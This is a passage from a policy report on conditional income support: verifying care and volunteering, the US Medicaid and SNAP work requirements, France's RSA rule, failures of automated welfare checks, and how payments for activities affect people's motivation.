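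## Deciding what counts and checking that people do it

The researchers in Malawi could check a girl's attendance in school ledgers, but no such record exists for an afternoon spent with an aging parent. A government that pays adults for study, care or volunteering has to define those activities, collect proof of them, judge the proof, penalize people who fall short and hear their appeals. Mistakes at any step can deny money to people who did what the government asked, or pay people who didn't.

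### From the definition to the appeal

De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, drafted three possible conditions for Atkinson's participation income. One would pay anyone who spends at least 10 hours a week in a job, studying at a college or university, volunteering for a charity, or caring for a dependent parent, child or spouse. This rule is easy to understand, but it would not pay someone for looking after a neighbor with dementia or for training outside a college. People could also set up charities just to exploit it.

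Another version would pay anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity". This wording fits the scheme's purpose, but it leaves caseworkers to decide what society values, and two of them may disagree about the same person. The last version would list approved jobs, courses, charities and kinds of care in a detailed table. Its drafters would have to foresee every useful thing a person might do, and the table would be so long that few claimants would know what it contained.

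In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, the philosophers Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work more narrowly, as activity that meets other people's needs. This includes unpaid care and volunteering but not reading or jogging. A scheme based on their definition would pay a former bookkeeper for driving a neighbor to the doctor, but perhaps not for studying history. Atkinson's scheme would have paid for both if officials had approved the course.

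Payroll and enrollment records make it easy to prove that someone is working or studying, but nobody records who cares for whom at home. De Wispelaere and Stirton argue that checking care properly would mean intruding on people's lives, while relying on people's own reports would invite cheating. Governments have tried both. Since 2016, US law has required states to log home visits by many of the care workers paid by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The log has to show who provided the care, where, and when the visit began and ended. Many states collect this through a phone app that records the worker's location.

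Britain's Carer's Allowance goes to people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week, the same number Atkinson suggested for a full contribution. Officials check that the disabled person receives a disability benefit, but largely take the carer's word for the hours.

A government could also ask charities and colleges to vouch for people, but then it has to trust those organizations. In Minnesota, people connected to the nonprofit Feeding Our Future claimed about $250 million in federal money during the pandemic for children's meals, most of which they never served. Some of them submitted lists of invented children. A jury convicted the group's founder in 2025.

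Officials who judge the proof will make mistakes, and these matter most when nearly everyone complies. In a hypothetical scheme, 960 of 1,000 recipients do the activity and 40 do not. If officials wrongly fail 5% of the people who complied and catch 80% of those who didn't, they fail 48 people who did the activity and 32 who did not.

| | Keep the payment | Lose the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Did the activity | 912 | 48 |
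| Did not do it | 8 | 32 |

The officials judge 944 of the 1,000 cases correctly, yet most of the people who lose the payment had done the activity. Demanding stronger proof would catch some of the 8 cheats they missed, but it would probably also fail more of the 912 honest people who kept their payment. The outcome also depends on whether officials, when the evidence is unclear, keep paying until they have proof that someone fell short or stop paying until the person proves they did the activity.

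People often lose benefits over administrative lapses. De Wispelaere and Stirton cite research on the main American cash welfare program, where most penalties were for missing an appointment or filling in a form badly, and some people lost their whole grant. They also doubt that penalties teach people to comply. Penalties may instead remove from the program the people who find compliance hardest, such as those who are ill or have no stable address.

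An appeal can restore a person's money, but not the time lost while waiting for it. The Gilmer Mirror's *Nebraska Rushed Medicaid Work Rules* (2026), a reprint of a KFF Health News story, describes Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old man in Omaha who learned in June that he had kidney cancer. He said a hospital then told him he had lost his Medicaid coverage, and a call center told him he had not met a new work requirement. He could hardly walk or breathe. He canceled a scan and other tests, and missed the chance to see a visiting specialist for another month. A government could protect people like McCreary by continuing to pay them until it has heard their appeals, but it would also pay some people with no case for a few more months.

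### The case against participation income

De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a participation income cannot be broad, strictly enforced and cheap to run at the same time, a problem they call a trilemma.

A government that insists on a broad and strict test has to pay many caseworkers and inspect people's lives closely. Supporters of a tough welfare system would object to the expense, and supporters of a basic income would object to the intrusion. A government could instead count only what it can check easily, mainly jobs and formal courses. That would exclude most care and volunteering, which were the reason to prefer a participation income to ordinary work requirements. Or it could keep the broad test and hardly enforce it. The payment would differ little from a basic income, and people who believe recipients owe something in return would withdraw their support. De Wispelaere and Stirton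 think the political compromise would collapse as soon as officials had to write the rules.

Atkinson's answer is that a UBI cannot win enough political support, so comparing a participation income with it is beside the point. He also never meant the condition to exclude many people. On that view, weak enforcement does little harm, because keeping out a few idlers was never the scheme's purpose. Weak enforcement is a bigger problem for the philosopher Stuart White, who supports a participation income because he thinks people who share in what others produce should contribute if they can.

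Atkinson's defenders can also point out that governments already recognize care without inspecting homes. Britain credits parents toward a state pension if they claim child benefit for a child under 12. Some parents who do little of the caring get the credit, but the scheme is cheap to run and few people object. De Wispelaere and Stirton concede that ordinary work requirements are costly to monitor and prone to error, and that even a UBI needs rules about who is a resident.

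Evidence from cash transfers weakens their assumption that a condition nobody enforces changes almost nothing. Morocco's labeled cash kept many children in school without any condition. If adults respond to a label even somewhat as those parents did, a loosely enforced participation income could lead to more volunteering than a UBI without taking money from anyone.

The political scientist Brian Barry guessed that a participation income might help to introduce a UBI, because it would be expensive and intrusive to run, and this would push governments to drop the condition. De Wispelaere and Stirton warn that governments might respond to the same problems by tightening the condition instead. The American experience since 2018 fits their warning better than Barry's guess.

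### Arkansas and the food stamp time limit

In June 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work, study, volunteering or similar activity. The rule first applied to people aged 30 to 49. Those who failed to report for three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. At first they could report only through a website, which closed every night.

KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Mandate Debuting in Nebraska to Much Dismay* reports that more than 18,000 people lost coverage, mostly over paperwork. They were nearly one in four of those subject to the rule. A federal judge stopped the rule in March 2019.

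Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states before and after the rule took effect. They estimated that more than 95% of the people it targeted already met its requirements or should have been exempt. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the uninsured share rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, and employment did not rise relative to the other states. A third of the people subject to the rule had heard nothing about it.

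If about 24% of people lost coverage but at most 5% had failed to do the activities, then around four in five of those who lost it had met the rule or qualified for an exemption. This is a rough calculation, since it combines the state's count with a survey of a slightly different group. The rule could hardly have raised employment, because the survey found so few people who were neither working nor exempt that the effect would have been hard to detect even if all of them had started work.

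Health insurance differs from income, and healthy people may not bother to report their hours to keep insurance they rarely use. Food stamps (SNAP) are closer to cash. Adults without young children can get them for only three months in any three years unless they work, train or take part in a work program for about 80 hours a month.

Colin Gray, Adam Leive and colleagues studied this time limit in Virginia, using state records of benefits and earnings. People became exempt at 50 at the time, so the researchers compared those just below that age with those just above it, who should otherwise have been similar. The time limit cut participation among people subject to it by about half, and homeless people were especially likely to lose their benefits. The researchers found no increase in employment. Another economist, Timothy Harris, compared places and years with and without the limit in national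 survey data and found that it raised employment by about one percentage point, a small gain next to the loss of benefits in Virginia.

Requirements sometimes increase work. In the 1990s, American states ran randomized trials of programs that required mothers on welfare to look for work or train, and often helped them find jobs and pay for child care. Many of these programs raised employment for a few years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) reviewed this research in 2022 and concluded that the requirements in cash welfare had increased employment, but that in both cash welfare and SNAP they had reduced people's benefits by more than they increased their earnings.

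The 2025 tax and spending law extended the SNAP time limit to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older. SNAP participation fell by 14%, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, according to Associated Press' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). The CBO had expected a slower fall. In Arizona, participation fell by about half, which officials blamed on their own difficulties in applying the new rules. The law also took SNAP away from some groups of immigrants, so the work rules do not explain the whole national decline.

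### Medicaid's new rule

The same law requires most states to apply a similar test to Medicaid from January 2027. The test covers adults aged 19 to 64 who gained Medicaid when their states expanded it, nearly 20 million people as of 2025. They must spend at least 80 hours a month working, studying or doing community service, or a mix of these, as the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicaid Work Rules* explains. Earning $580 a month, the pay for 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, also counts, so a state can confirm that someone complies by looking up their earnings, without asking about their hours.

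The law exempts parents of children under 14, pregnant women and people too frail to work, among others. It comes closer than most American programs to Atkinson's test because it counts study and volunteering. But people who don't comply can lose medical care, and a parent whose youngest child is 14 gets no credit for raising them.

Not all states are ready to enforce Medicaid's work requirement. In November 2026, CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, gave states the option to delay enforcement until July 1, 2027. States that use the delay must still check whether people comply, but they can suspend denials and disenrollments, as KFF explains in *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). States have until December 11, 2026, to decide. About a dozen have indicated that they will use the delay, while Iowa went ahead with a December 1 start.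 Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to repeal the requirement, though President Trump could veto a repeal.

Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement on May 1, 2026, eight months early. By the end of August, the state had denied 557 applications and dropped 533 people because of the requirement, according to the advocacy group Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*. State officials call the rollout very successful and note that 93% of existing enrollees kept their coverage. But the new law requires people to renew twice a year. If 7% lost coverage at each renewal and none regained it, the total would reach about 14% after a year.

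Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that 92% of the people dropped at renewal had failed to supply information the state asked for. The center opposes the rule and attributes these losses to red tape. Galewitz (2026) interprets the state's data the same way in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*. But someone who isn't working has little reason to send in the forms, so some of these people may not have met the requirement. The state does not know how many met it. Another 4,434 applicants failed to enroll for "any other reason", and the state has not explained how many gave up on the paperwork.

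Of the 2,449 people in the Georgetown figures who renewed by meeting the activity requirement, 97% did so through their earnings. The other 73 or so qualified by counting hours of work, study or community service. Most people who kept their coverage without meeting the requirement were exempt, mainly as parents or because of poor health. Nebraska's rules accept many kinds of activity, but in practice the test has been almost entirely a check on wages and exemptions, as De Wispelaere and Stirton predicted would happen when a government counts what it can easily see.

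If AI left most people without wages, checking wages would confirm few people's activities. H.R. 1 partly allows for this by letting states excuse people from the Medicaid work requirement in places with very high unemployment. Nebraska has done so for Dawson County after a plant closed, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*. The exception applies automatically and lasts until unemployment in the county falls. If many counties qualified at once, the requirement would lapse in much of the country, unless Congress kept it and made people prove that they were studying or volunteering instead.

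National forecasts of the losses vary widely. The Washington Times (2026) reports that CMS expects 2.3 million people to lose Medicaid in 2027 and more than 3 million a year after that, while the Urban Institute, a research organization, projects between 4.9 million and 10.1 million in 2028. The losses depend heavily on how many people states can check without asking them for anything.

Administering a conditional benefit can also cost more than the benefit itself. Georgia's small Medicaid expansion has had a work requirement since 2023. The state expected about 25,000 people to enroll in the first year, but only about 4,200 did. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, found that the state had spent about twice as much on administering the program as on health care. Much of the administrative spending went to building computer systems, so the cost per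 person would fall if more people enrolled. Nebraska budgeted $8.2 million over two years for contractors to handle the work requirement and other Medicaid changes. That comes to less than $60 a year for each of the 70,000 people subject to the rule.

### France's 15 hours

France applies a broader test to a cash benefit. Since January 2025, the law has required people on the *revenu de solidarité active* (RSA), the minimum income for working-age adults, to register with the national employment service and sign a contract that normally includes at least 15 hours of activity a week. The RSA pays about 650 euros a month to a single person without other income.

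The 15 hours can include training, writing a CV, short placements, driving lessons or volunteering with an association, but they are not unpaid work for an employer. An adviser agrees the plan with each person and can lower the hours to suit their circumstances. People with health problems or disabilities can ask for an exemption, as can single parents who cannot find child care.

This resembles De Wispelaere and Stirton's second draft, which relies on judgment. A good adviser can accept an activity that no table would have listed. But two people with the same problems may get different contracts, and the adviser has to know each person well enough to write a sensible contract.

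Under a decree of May 2025, authorities can suspend at least 30% of the payment for a month or two after a first failure, and for longer after repeated ones. Single people can lose the whole amount, but larger households keep at least half. People who start to comply can recover the withheld money. These rules are gentler than those in Arkansas, where a person who had missed three reports could not return until the next year, even if they began working the following day.

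France did not randomly assign recipients to the 15-hour requirement, so it will be hard to separate the rule's effect from changes in the economy. The government first tested the approach in selected areas, but those areas also gave recipients more support than usual, which could explain a gain in employment there.

### AI-made proof and automated checks

AI makes it easier to fake proof that a person has done something. It can write an essay for a course, answer the kind of quiz that second graders in Dallas took to show they had read a book, or compose a diary of visits to an elderly neighbor, along with photographs and letters of thanks. If a government paid for such evidence, a claimant could produce it in minutes.

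Tests designed to catch machines do not solve this problem. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he built to answer online surveys passed 99.8% of the checks that researchers use to identify careless or automated respondents. It could maintain a consistent personality and imitate a human's typing and reading speed. An adult learner using such an agent could collect a payment for an online course without learning anything.

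Officials would have to rely more on what they or someone they trust can see in person, such as a supervised exam, a class register or a charity's sign-in sheet. Such proof is harder to fake, but it costs more and burdens some of the people who most need the money. A woman who studies at night while her father sleeps can finish an online module, but she can't easily travel to an exam center. Some fraud would also move from individuals to the organizations that certify attendance, as in Minnesota.

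The same technology makes some checks cheap. CMS (2026) issued the national rules for the Medicaid requirement in June 2026 and promoted automation, data matching and real-time verification. The federal government is offering $200 million in grants, and technology companies have committed more than $600 million in support. A spokesperson for Nebraska's health department told KFF Health News that about 72% of people subject to the rule probably wouldn't have to do anything, because the state could use databases to confirm their work or exemption. States plan to draw on medical claims and on data held by credit rating agencies.

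This kind of automation prevents errors for people whose circumstances appear in records, but it is less useful for illness. KFF Health News' *Trump’s Medicaid Work Rules Force States To Scrap Plans and Rework Systems* reports that states were ready to draw up lists of diseases that would exempt people. Under the federal rule, the exemption instead depends on whether a condition significantly impairs the person's ability to comply, which a list of diagnoses cannot settle. In 2027 people can attest to their own frailty, but after that they can do so only once per enrollment period, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Issues IFC on Medicaid Work Requirements*. There are even fewer records of care by relatives than of illness.

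Automated processing can also spread one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Its system, known as Robodebt, divided a person's yearly income equally across 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and then lost their job appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported nothing. The government demanded money from more than 400,000 people before it accepted that the method was unlawful. The system used simple arithmetic, not AI, and it left people to prove their earnings when they often no longer had their old payslips.

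Amsterdam took much more care. The city built a machine-learning model to pick out welfare applications to investigate, consulted experts and welfare recipients, and corrected the model when it found bias against people of foreign background. Lighthouse Reports and *MIT Technology Review* reported in June 2025 that, in the live trial, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often and was no better than caseworkers at finding problem applications. The city abandoned it. Newer systems can read documents and hold conversations, so they may do better, but few governments would test them as thoroughly as Amsterdam did.

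Good data do not help if officials fail to act on them. In Britain, carers who earn more than a set limit lose their entire Carer's Allowance. The government has long received automatic alerts when a carer's earnings pass the limit, but officials left many of them unexamined for years, then demanded thousands of pounds from carers who had gone slightly over. After an independent review in November 2025, the government agreed to reassess around 200,000 cases.

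De Wispelaere and Stirton's trilemma includes two drawbacks of strict enforcement, the expense for the government and the intrusion for recipients. AI changes the trilemma because software can reduce the expense by observing people more closely. A phone could confirm that a son spent four hours at his mother's house, and a microphone could establish whether he talked to her. Enforcement that was once too expensive might become affordable, which would remove a practical limit on how closely a government can watch people. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that such monitoring would weaken the son's own wish to visit, though nobody has tested this on people caring for relatives.

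Recipients can also use AI to explain a letter, find a missing document or draft an appeal, which might prevent many of the losses that Arkansas and Nebraska recorded. It would help least with people who don't open the letter, and many machine-written appeals could slow down the hearings that honest claimants rely on.

### Power over people without other income

Whoever approves the activities gains power over people who depend on the payment. An official could approve a charity that the government likes and reject one that organizes protests. A recipient who wants to keep her income may then avoid the second group, even if nobody orders her to. De Wispelaere and Stirton describe a less visible form of the same problem in existing welfare offices, where overworked caseworkers tell only some clients about their options and apply penalties unevenly.

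Workers also face pressure from employers, but they can usually look for another job. In an economy with few jobs, there would be only one payer. Kasy and Lehner argue that a secure income lets people stand up to a welfare official. Their argument is strongest in such an economy, because a person with nothing else to live on has the most to lose by complaining.

In 2011 Cait Reilly, a geology graduate in Birmingham, was volunteering at a museum while she claimed unemployment benefit. Officials told her she could lose the benefit unless she joined a scheme that included two weeks of unpaid work at Poundland, a discount store. Both activities were useful to somebody, but officials decided which one counted. In February 2013 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had not set out its schemes properly in law. The next month Parliament passed an act that made the past penalties valid.

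Supporters of conditions reply that governments can write rules to limit officials and that courts can enforce them. In 1963 the US Supreme Court held that South Carolina could not refuse unemployment benefits to a Seventh-day Adventist because she would not work on Saturdays. In 1970 it required officials to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, since a person without other income cannot wait for one. Courts could also stop an agency from excluding a charity because of its politics, and a published list of approved activities would make such favoritism easier to prove.

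Courts do not always protect recipients. A year after the ruling on hearings, the Supreme Court allowed New York to end payments to a mother who refused to let a caseworker visit her home. The judge stopped the Arkansas rule after ten months, when more than 18,000 people had already lost coverage. Legal protection also works best against clear decisions, such as a letter that ends a payment, and does little for someone who quietly gives up a cause for fear of losing her income.

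Germany's Constitutional Court went furthest in limiting benefit cuts. In 2019 it ruled that the state must secure a dignified minimum for everyone, so it struck down cuts of 60% or more to the basic benefit for unemployed people but allowed cuts of up to 30%. It left room to withdraw the whole benefit from someone who refuses a suitable paid job without good reason. In October 2025 the governing parties agreed on much harsher penalties, including the loss of all payments for people who repeatedly miss appointments. If paid jobs became scarce, the exception for people who refuse one would rarely apply unless legislators and judges treated approved activities like jobs.

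## How to design payments for activities

Giving people money is simpler than checking how they spend their time, so a government needs a good reason to tie income support to activities. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) work out what would count as one by asking how an ideal planner would share out work and income as machines replace human labor.

### The economic case for paying

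The planner wants the greatest total well-being and counts everyone equally, so she gives everyone the same income but assigns more work to people who produce more. As machines improve, an hour of human work adds less to output, and extra goods matter less to people who already have plenty. The planner then phases out work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, because their free time is worth more than their output. Welfare systems that make the least productive people work for their benefits do the opposite.

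A teacher who loves teaching should continue even if machines do her job better and her work no longer adds to output, but the planner need not pay or require her to, because she would choose to anyway. Korinek and Juelfs find only two reasons to encourage people to work more than they would choose to. Their work may benefit others in ways they ignore, for example by creating social ties or political stability. Or they may misjudge their own interests, like a lonely man who turns down a job that would have given him company and a routine. For the same two reasons, the planner would sometimes tax work instead, since commuters slow each other down and some people work long hours when they would be happier at home with their families.

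The payment that corrects for both problems, in dollars per hour, is

s = e + (b − p)

where

- s is the payment for an hour of the activity;
- e is what the hour is worth to other people;
- b is what the hour is really worth to the person doing it, apart from the pay;
- p is what that person expects it to be worth.

Suppose an hour spent visiting a lonely neighbor is worth $8 to the neighbor. The visitor would get $5 worth of company from it but expects only $3. The payment should be 8 + (5 − 3) = $10. If the visitor judged the visit correctly, the payment should be $8. A government could roughly estimate the neighbor's benefit, e, from what home aides earn, but it would struggle to estimate how much the visitor undervalues the visit, b − p.

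That number may often be small. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran an experiment with 745 people in refugee camps in Bangladesh. One group got paid work, another got the same value in weekly cash, and a third got neither. Work improved people's well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone brought no improvement and that the benefits of work were concentrated among men. These workers knew that the work was good for them, so a government could have helped them by offering it, without pushing them into it. But they had already tried it, and people who have never volunteered may underestimate how much they would like it.

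Korinek and Juelfs oppose making income support conditional on work. They argue that people disagree about which benefits work brings, and that a government that enforces one view imposes it on everyone else. There may also be better ways to provide the same benefits. Losing a job tends to make people unhappy, while retiring tends to make them happier, partly because society regards retirement as earned and has customs and institutions for retired people. Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that, once human labor is no longer worth its cost, people would be best off with an unconditional income and new sources of company and purpose. Until then, they would support jobs for people who want them.

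The model in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* includes no alternatives to work, so the conjecture is not one of its results. The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version is more cautious, stating only that the planner might do better with alternatives.

### When payment changes motivation

The formula assumes that a payment adds to people's own reasons for an activity without changing them, but admiration complicates this. In *Laws and Norms* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2025), the planner reduces the payment by the value of the admiration the activity earns. People judge each other by comparison, so when volunteers look better, everyone else looks worse, and society as a whole gains nothing from the admiration. If the hope of looking good motivates the person visiting a neighbor as much as $4 an hour would, the payment should be $6 instead of $10.

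Admiration is strongest for doing things that hardly anyone does, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, and shame is strongest for breaking norms that nearly everyone follows, such as not mistreating one's children. Bénabou and Tirole therefore find that payments should be lowest for very rare and very common behavior and highest for things that some people do and others don't. This holds when most people have a moderate amount of public spirit and few have a great deal or almost none.

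In *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*, Hwang and Bowles (2014) consider a planner who knows that payment weakens motivation. They distinguish between harm from the mere presence of a payment and harm that grows with its size. Suppose the visitor's own wish to help is worth $6 an hour to her, and the government wants to raise her total motivation by $10, to $16. If any payment removes $4 of her own motivation, the government has to pay $14, and a payment of $3 would leave her with less reason to visit than she had before (6 − 4 + 3 = $5). If each dollar of payment instead removes 20 cents of her own motivation, the government has to pay $12.50, and even a small payment helps.

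In both cases the government has to pay more than if motivation had stayed the same, although people usually conclude from crowding out that it should pay less. But larger payments cost more to fund and administer, and at some point the government does better to pay nothing. In one of Hwang and Bowles's illustrations, the best payment rises as crowding out gets worse, then drops to zero once the mere offer of money destroys more than about 57% of people's public spirit.

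Actual crowding out can be much weaker than this. Hwang and Bowles describe a laboratory game in which people chose how much to give to a common project. Without a bonus, selfish players would have given 25 units, but players gave 37 on average. A small bonus for the most generous player made no significant difference, and a large one raised the average to 53, about what selfish players would have given with the same bonus. Hwang and Bowles report an estimate that the presence of a bonus removed about a fifth of the effect of generosity, and that each further unit of bonus raised giving by 26% less than it would have if motivation had not changed. These estimates are a rough guide at best, because they come from only two sizes of bonus and players competed for the bonus.

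### Three schemes compared

Here are three ways a government could support people who have no wages. It could pay everyone $1,000 a month. It could pay $1,000 only to those who do 25 approved hours a week, or about 108 a month. Or it could pay everyone an income floor of $700 and add an activity supplement of $10 an hour for up to 30 hours a month. The table shows what four people would receive each month.

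| | $1,000 for everyone | $1,000 for 25 hours a week | $700 floor plus $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers 25 hours a week | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Volunteers 7 hours a week | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Cares for his mother 40 hours a week but fails the paperwork | $1,000 | $0 | $700 |
| Does nothing on the list | $1,000 | $0 | $700 |

The strict condition treats the son who cares for his mother the same as someone who does nothing. It also pays nothing for the first 107 hours of the month and $1,000 for the 108th, although the formula bases the pay for each hour on its value.

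To compare costs, suppose the scheme covers 1,000 people, and 300 of them would care, study or volunteer for 25 hours a week whatever the government did. Under the strict condition, 500 of the other 700 start doing 25 hours a week. With the supplement, 200 of them start doing 30 hours a month. In both cases, one in ten people who do the activity fail to prove it, and checking costs $20 a month per claimant. The numbers of people who start are guesses, since no trial has tested such a scheme.

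| | $1,000 for everyone | $1,000 for 25 hours a week | $700 floor plus $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total monthly cost | $1,000,000 | $736,000 | $845,000 |
| Cost above $700 for everyone | $300,000 | $36,000 | $145,000 |
| Additional hours a month | 0 | 54,000 | 6,000 |
| Cost per additional hour | – | $0.67 | $24 |
| People who receive nothing | 0 | 280 | 0 |

The strict condition appears to cost only 67 cents per additional hour because the government stops supporting 280 people, 80 of whom did the required activities. Worse administration would make this figure even lower. If one in five people failed the paperwork, the scheme would cost less than paying everyone $700, and the additional hours would seem to cost nothing. If the government had to support the 280 people through another program at $700 a month each, each additional hour would cost $4.30.

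That is still far cheaper for the government than $24, but much of the burden falls on the people who do the activity. The strict condition pays about $9 an hour, slightly less than the supplement, yet 300 more people take part under it. These 300 would turn down $10 an hour if they had $700 to live on. They give up time they value more than the pay because they would otherwise have no income.

The $24 is also more than society gives up for an additional hour under the supplement. More than half of the supplement money goes to people who were already caring or volunteering, and since they have no wages, it serves as income support. The newcomers chose to take part for $10 an hour, so their time is worth at most that much to them, and checking adds less than $2 per additional hour. If an additional hour is worth $12 or more to other people, the supplement is probably worthwhile, setting aside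 the cost of raising taxes. Crowding out would weaken the case. If the 300 existing volunteers and carers each did five fewer hours a month, the government would pay $32 for each additional hour instead of $24.

On this evidence, the best design is a secure income floor with a modest supplement for approved activities. People who are too ill or disabled to take part should receive the full $1,000, just as they would have qualified for Atkinson's participation income.

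### How much to pay, and for what

Token payments carry the most risk. Students who kept 1% of what they collected for charity raised less than unpaid students, possibly because being paid at all weakened their motivation. But small payments can work, and in Malawi $5 a month kept girls in school as well as larger sums did. Those families were very poor, and many had no strong wish to keep a daughter in school, so the payment had little motivation to weaken. Where people already do something out of kindness, a government should pay an amount they would consider fair for their time or thank them and pay nothing.

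A program should also try asking people to volunteer. Blood donors responded more to a phone call than to lottery tickets, and students offered to help at a conference as readily without pay as for 10 euros an hour. Hiring a volunteer coordinator to call people might therefore bring in more hours than spending the same money on supplements, without creating paperwork for the people called.

People need to know how to earn the money. The New York students who were paid for test scores could not say how to raise their scores, so a supplement for study should pay for attending classes and finishing assignments. Since people can attend without learning, the government should test a random sample of learners but not tie anyone's payment to the results. For care and visiting, it could ask the people who receive the help whether they want it to continue.

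### Giving the money back

In Gothenburg, letting women give the payment to charity restored their willingness to be examined as blood donors. *Forgoing earned incentives to signal pure motives* (Kirgios, Chang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people would also give up money they had already earned.

Their larger trial involved 17,968 members of an American gym chain who had just completed a four-week exercise program, earning an average of $2.04 for taking part. An email invited them to claim the money or donate it back to the program. For a randomly chosen group, it also suggested that they "treat the healthy habits you've kick-started" as their reward. In this group 91.14% gave up the money, compared with 90.27% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Kirgios and colleagues estimated the effect at about 1 percentage point.

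Anyone who ignored the email counted as a donor, so the high rates do not show that nine in ten people wanted to donate. The reminder itself had a small effect, which was stronger among people who had gone to the gym more often and weaker the longer people waited for the email. People who had earned more were less likely to give the money up.

A smaller online experiment gives a better idea of what people do when they have to choose. Kirgios and colleagues paid 763 people $2 each to write a letter to a child in the hospital, then let them give back as much as they liked. Without a reminder, 27% gave back some of the money. The share was 41% when the researchers suggested that participants treat the joy and hope they had spread as their reward, and 29% when the researchers mentioned letter-writing practice instead. The people who gave up more money were just as willing to write another letter,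 so the request does not seem to have put them off.

Neither experiment shows whether giving up a reward makes people more likely to repeat the activity without pay, or whether the reminder would still work if they expected it. The sums were tiny, and few people without wages would give up $300 a month. The government could let people donate part of an activity supplement by ticking a box, but it should keep paying anyone who does not reply. If silence counted as a donation, people who missed a letter would lose income, as thousands did in Arkansas.

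### Who can see the payment

Earlier research that Kirgios and colleagues review suggests that payment can reduce people's effort to help others when someone is watching, and their effort on things they enjoy when they act in private. Programs should therefore pay discreetly for activities like visiting a neighbor, and be cautious about paying for activities like reading even when nobody else knows.

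People also volunteer partly because others notice, so a government should make the activity visible and the payment hard to see. It could thank volunteers at a public event and add the supplement to the monthly transfer that everyone receives. Some neighbors will still suspect that volunteers do it for the money, because they will know that the supplement exists, but this should matter less when most people have no wages.

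### Temporary payments and threats of loss

The floor should be permanent, because the protection that unconditional cash gave Malawian girls disappeared when the money stopped. It should also grow with the economy. Korinek and Juelfs suggest starting a small basic income now and linking it to non-labor income, so that it rises automatically if a larger share of income comes from machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, likewise warn that a basic income fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy.

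The supplement could instead stay at a fixed amount. As the floor rose, it would make up a smaller part of people's income, and the pressure to take part would ease without a vote to abolish the scheme. This would also reduce the danger Anthropic sees in measures that outlast the conditions they were designed for. If many elderly people still needed human care, the government could raise the rate for that work.

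Supplements for learning a skill or starting a habit can be temporary, because the Swedish vaccination payment did no lasting harm. But after the attendance reward in Indian slum schools ended, the children who had attended least came less often than before. A government should announce the end date at the start, keep offering the course or club without payment, and follow up with the people who found it hardest to take part. A daughter who looks after her father needs support for as long as she does so, because she still has to pay rent even if she wants to care for him.

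A government could pay everyone $700 plus $300 for doing an approved activity, or it could pay $1,000 and deduct $300 from people who don't do one. The sums are the same, but people may see the deduction as a sign of distrust. Hwang and Bowles suggest that, for this reason, penalties may crowd out motivation more than rewards do. Evidence from practice is mixed. Warnings of an audit did not discourage members of a German church who had been paying their tax voluntarily. In Chicago, threatening to take back money already handed over raised students' test scores at least as much as promising money did.

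The stronger argument for a reward is that it limits the harm from mistakes. If officials pay in advance and later decide that someone did not qualify, that person may owe money they have already spent, as British carers did. When payment comes within a few weeks of the activity, a mistake costs the claimant only part of one payment, which they can recover on appeal. Nobody should have to repay a supplement unless they deliberately lied.

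### A list of activities or free choice

A fixed list of approved activities makes claims easier to check, but it will leave out useful activities that nobody thought of. Korinek and Juelfs's worry that governments will impose their own idea of a useful life applies most strongly to a short list. If people can choose any activity, they may feel less controlled, but officials will have little to check.

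The income floor lets the government accept most claims without checking them and check only a random few. At worst, everyone in the third scheme would claim 30 hours and do none, and the government would pay everyone $1,000, which is what the first scheme costs, plus the cost of checking. De Wispelaere and Stirton's trilemma is harder to escape when the whole $1,000 depends on the test, because each false claim costs more and each wrongful refusal leaves someone with nothing.

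A workable list of approved activities could have a few broad categories, such as care, courses, volunteering and public service. People could also declare up to ten hours a month of anything else that helps others or teaches them something. A broad list would reduce the risk that people neglect unpaid activities, as the Houston students did.

Bénabou and Tirole give another reason to keep payments modest. People assume the government knows how public-spirited citizens are, so if it offers a lot of money for one good deed, they may conclude that others will not do such things for free. They then feel less pressure to do the good deeds that the government doesn't pay for. A large payment for visiting old people, for instance, could make it seem normal not to help a neighbor move a sofa. Bénabou and Tirole also show that a generous payment can strengthen motivation when it signals how much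 good an activity does. A government should therefore explain why the activity matters when it announces the payment, as Morocco did when it labeled its cash as support for education.

### Paying for civic participation

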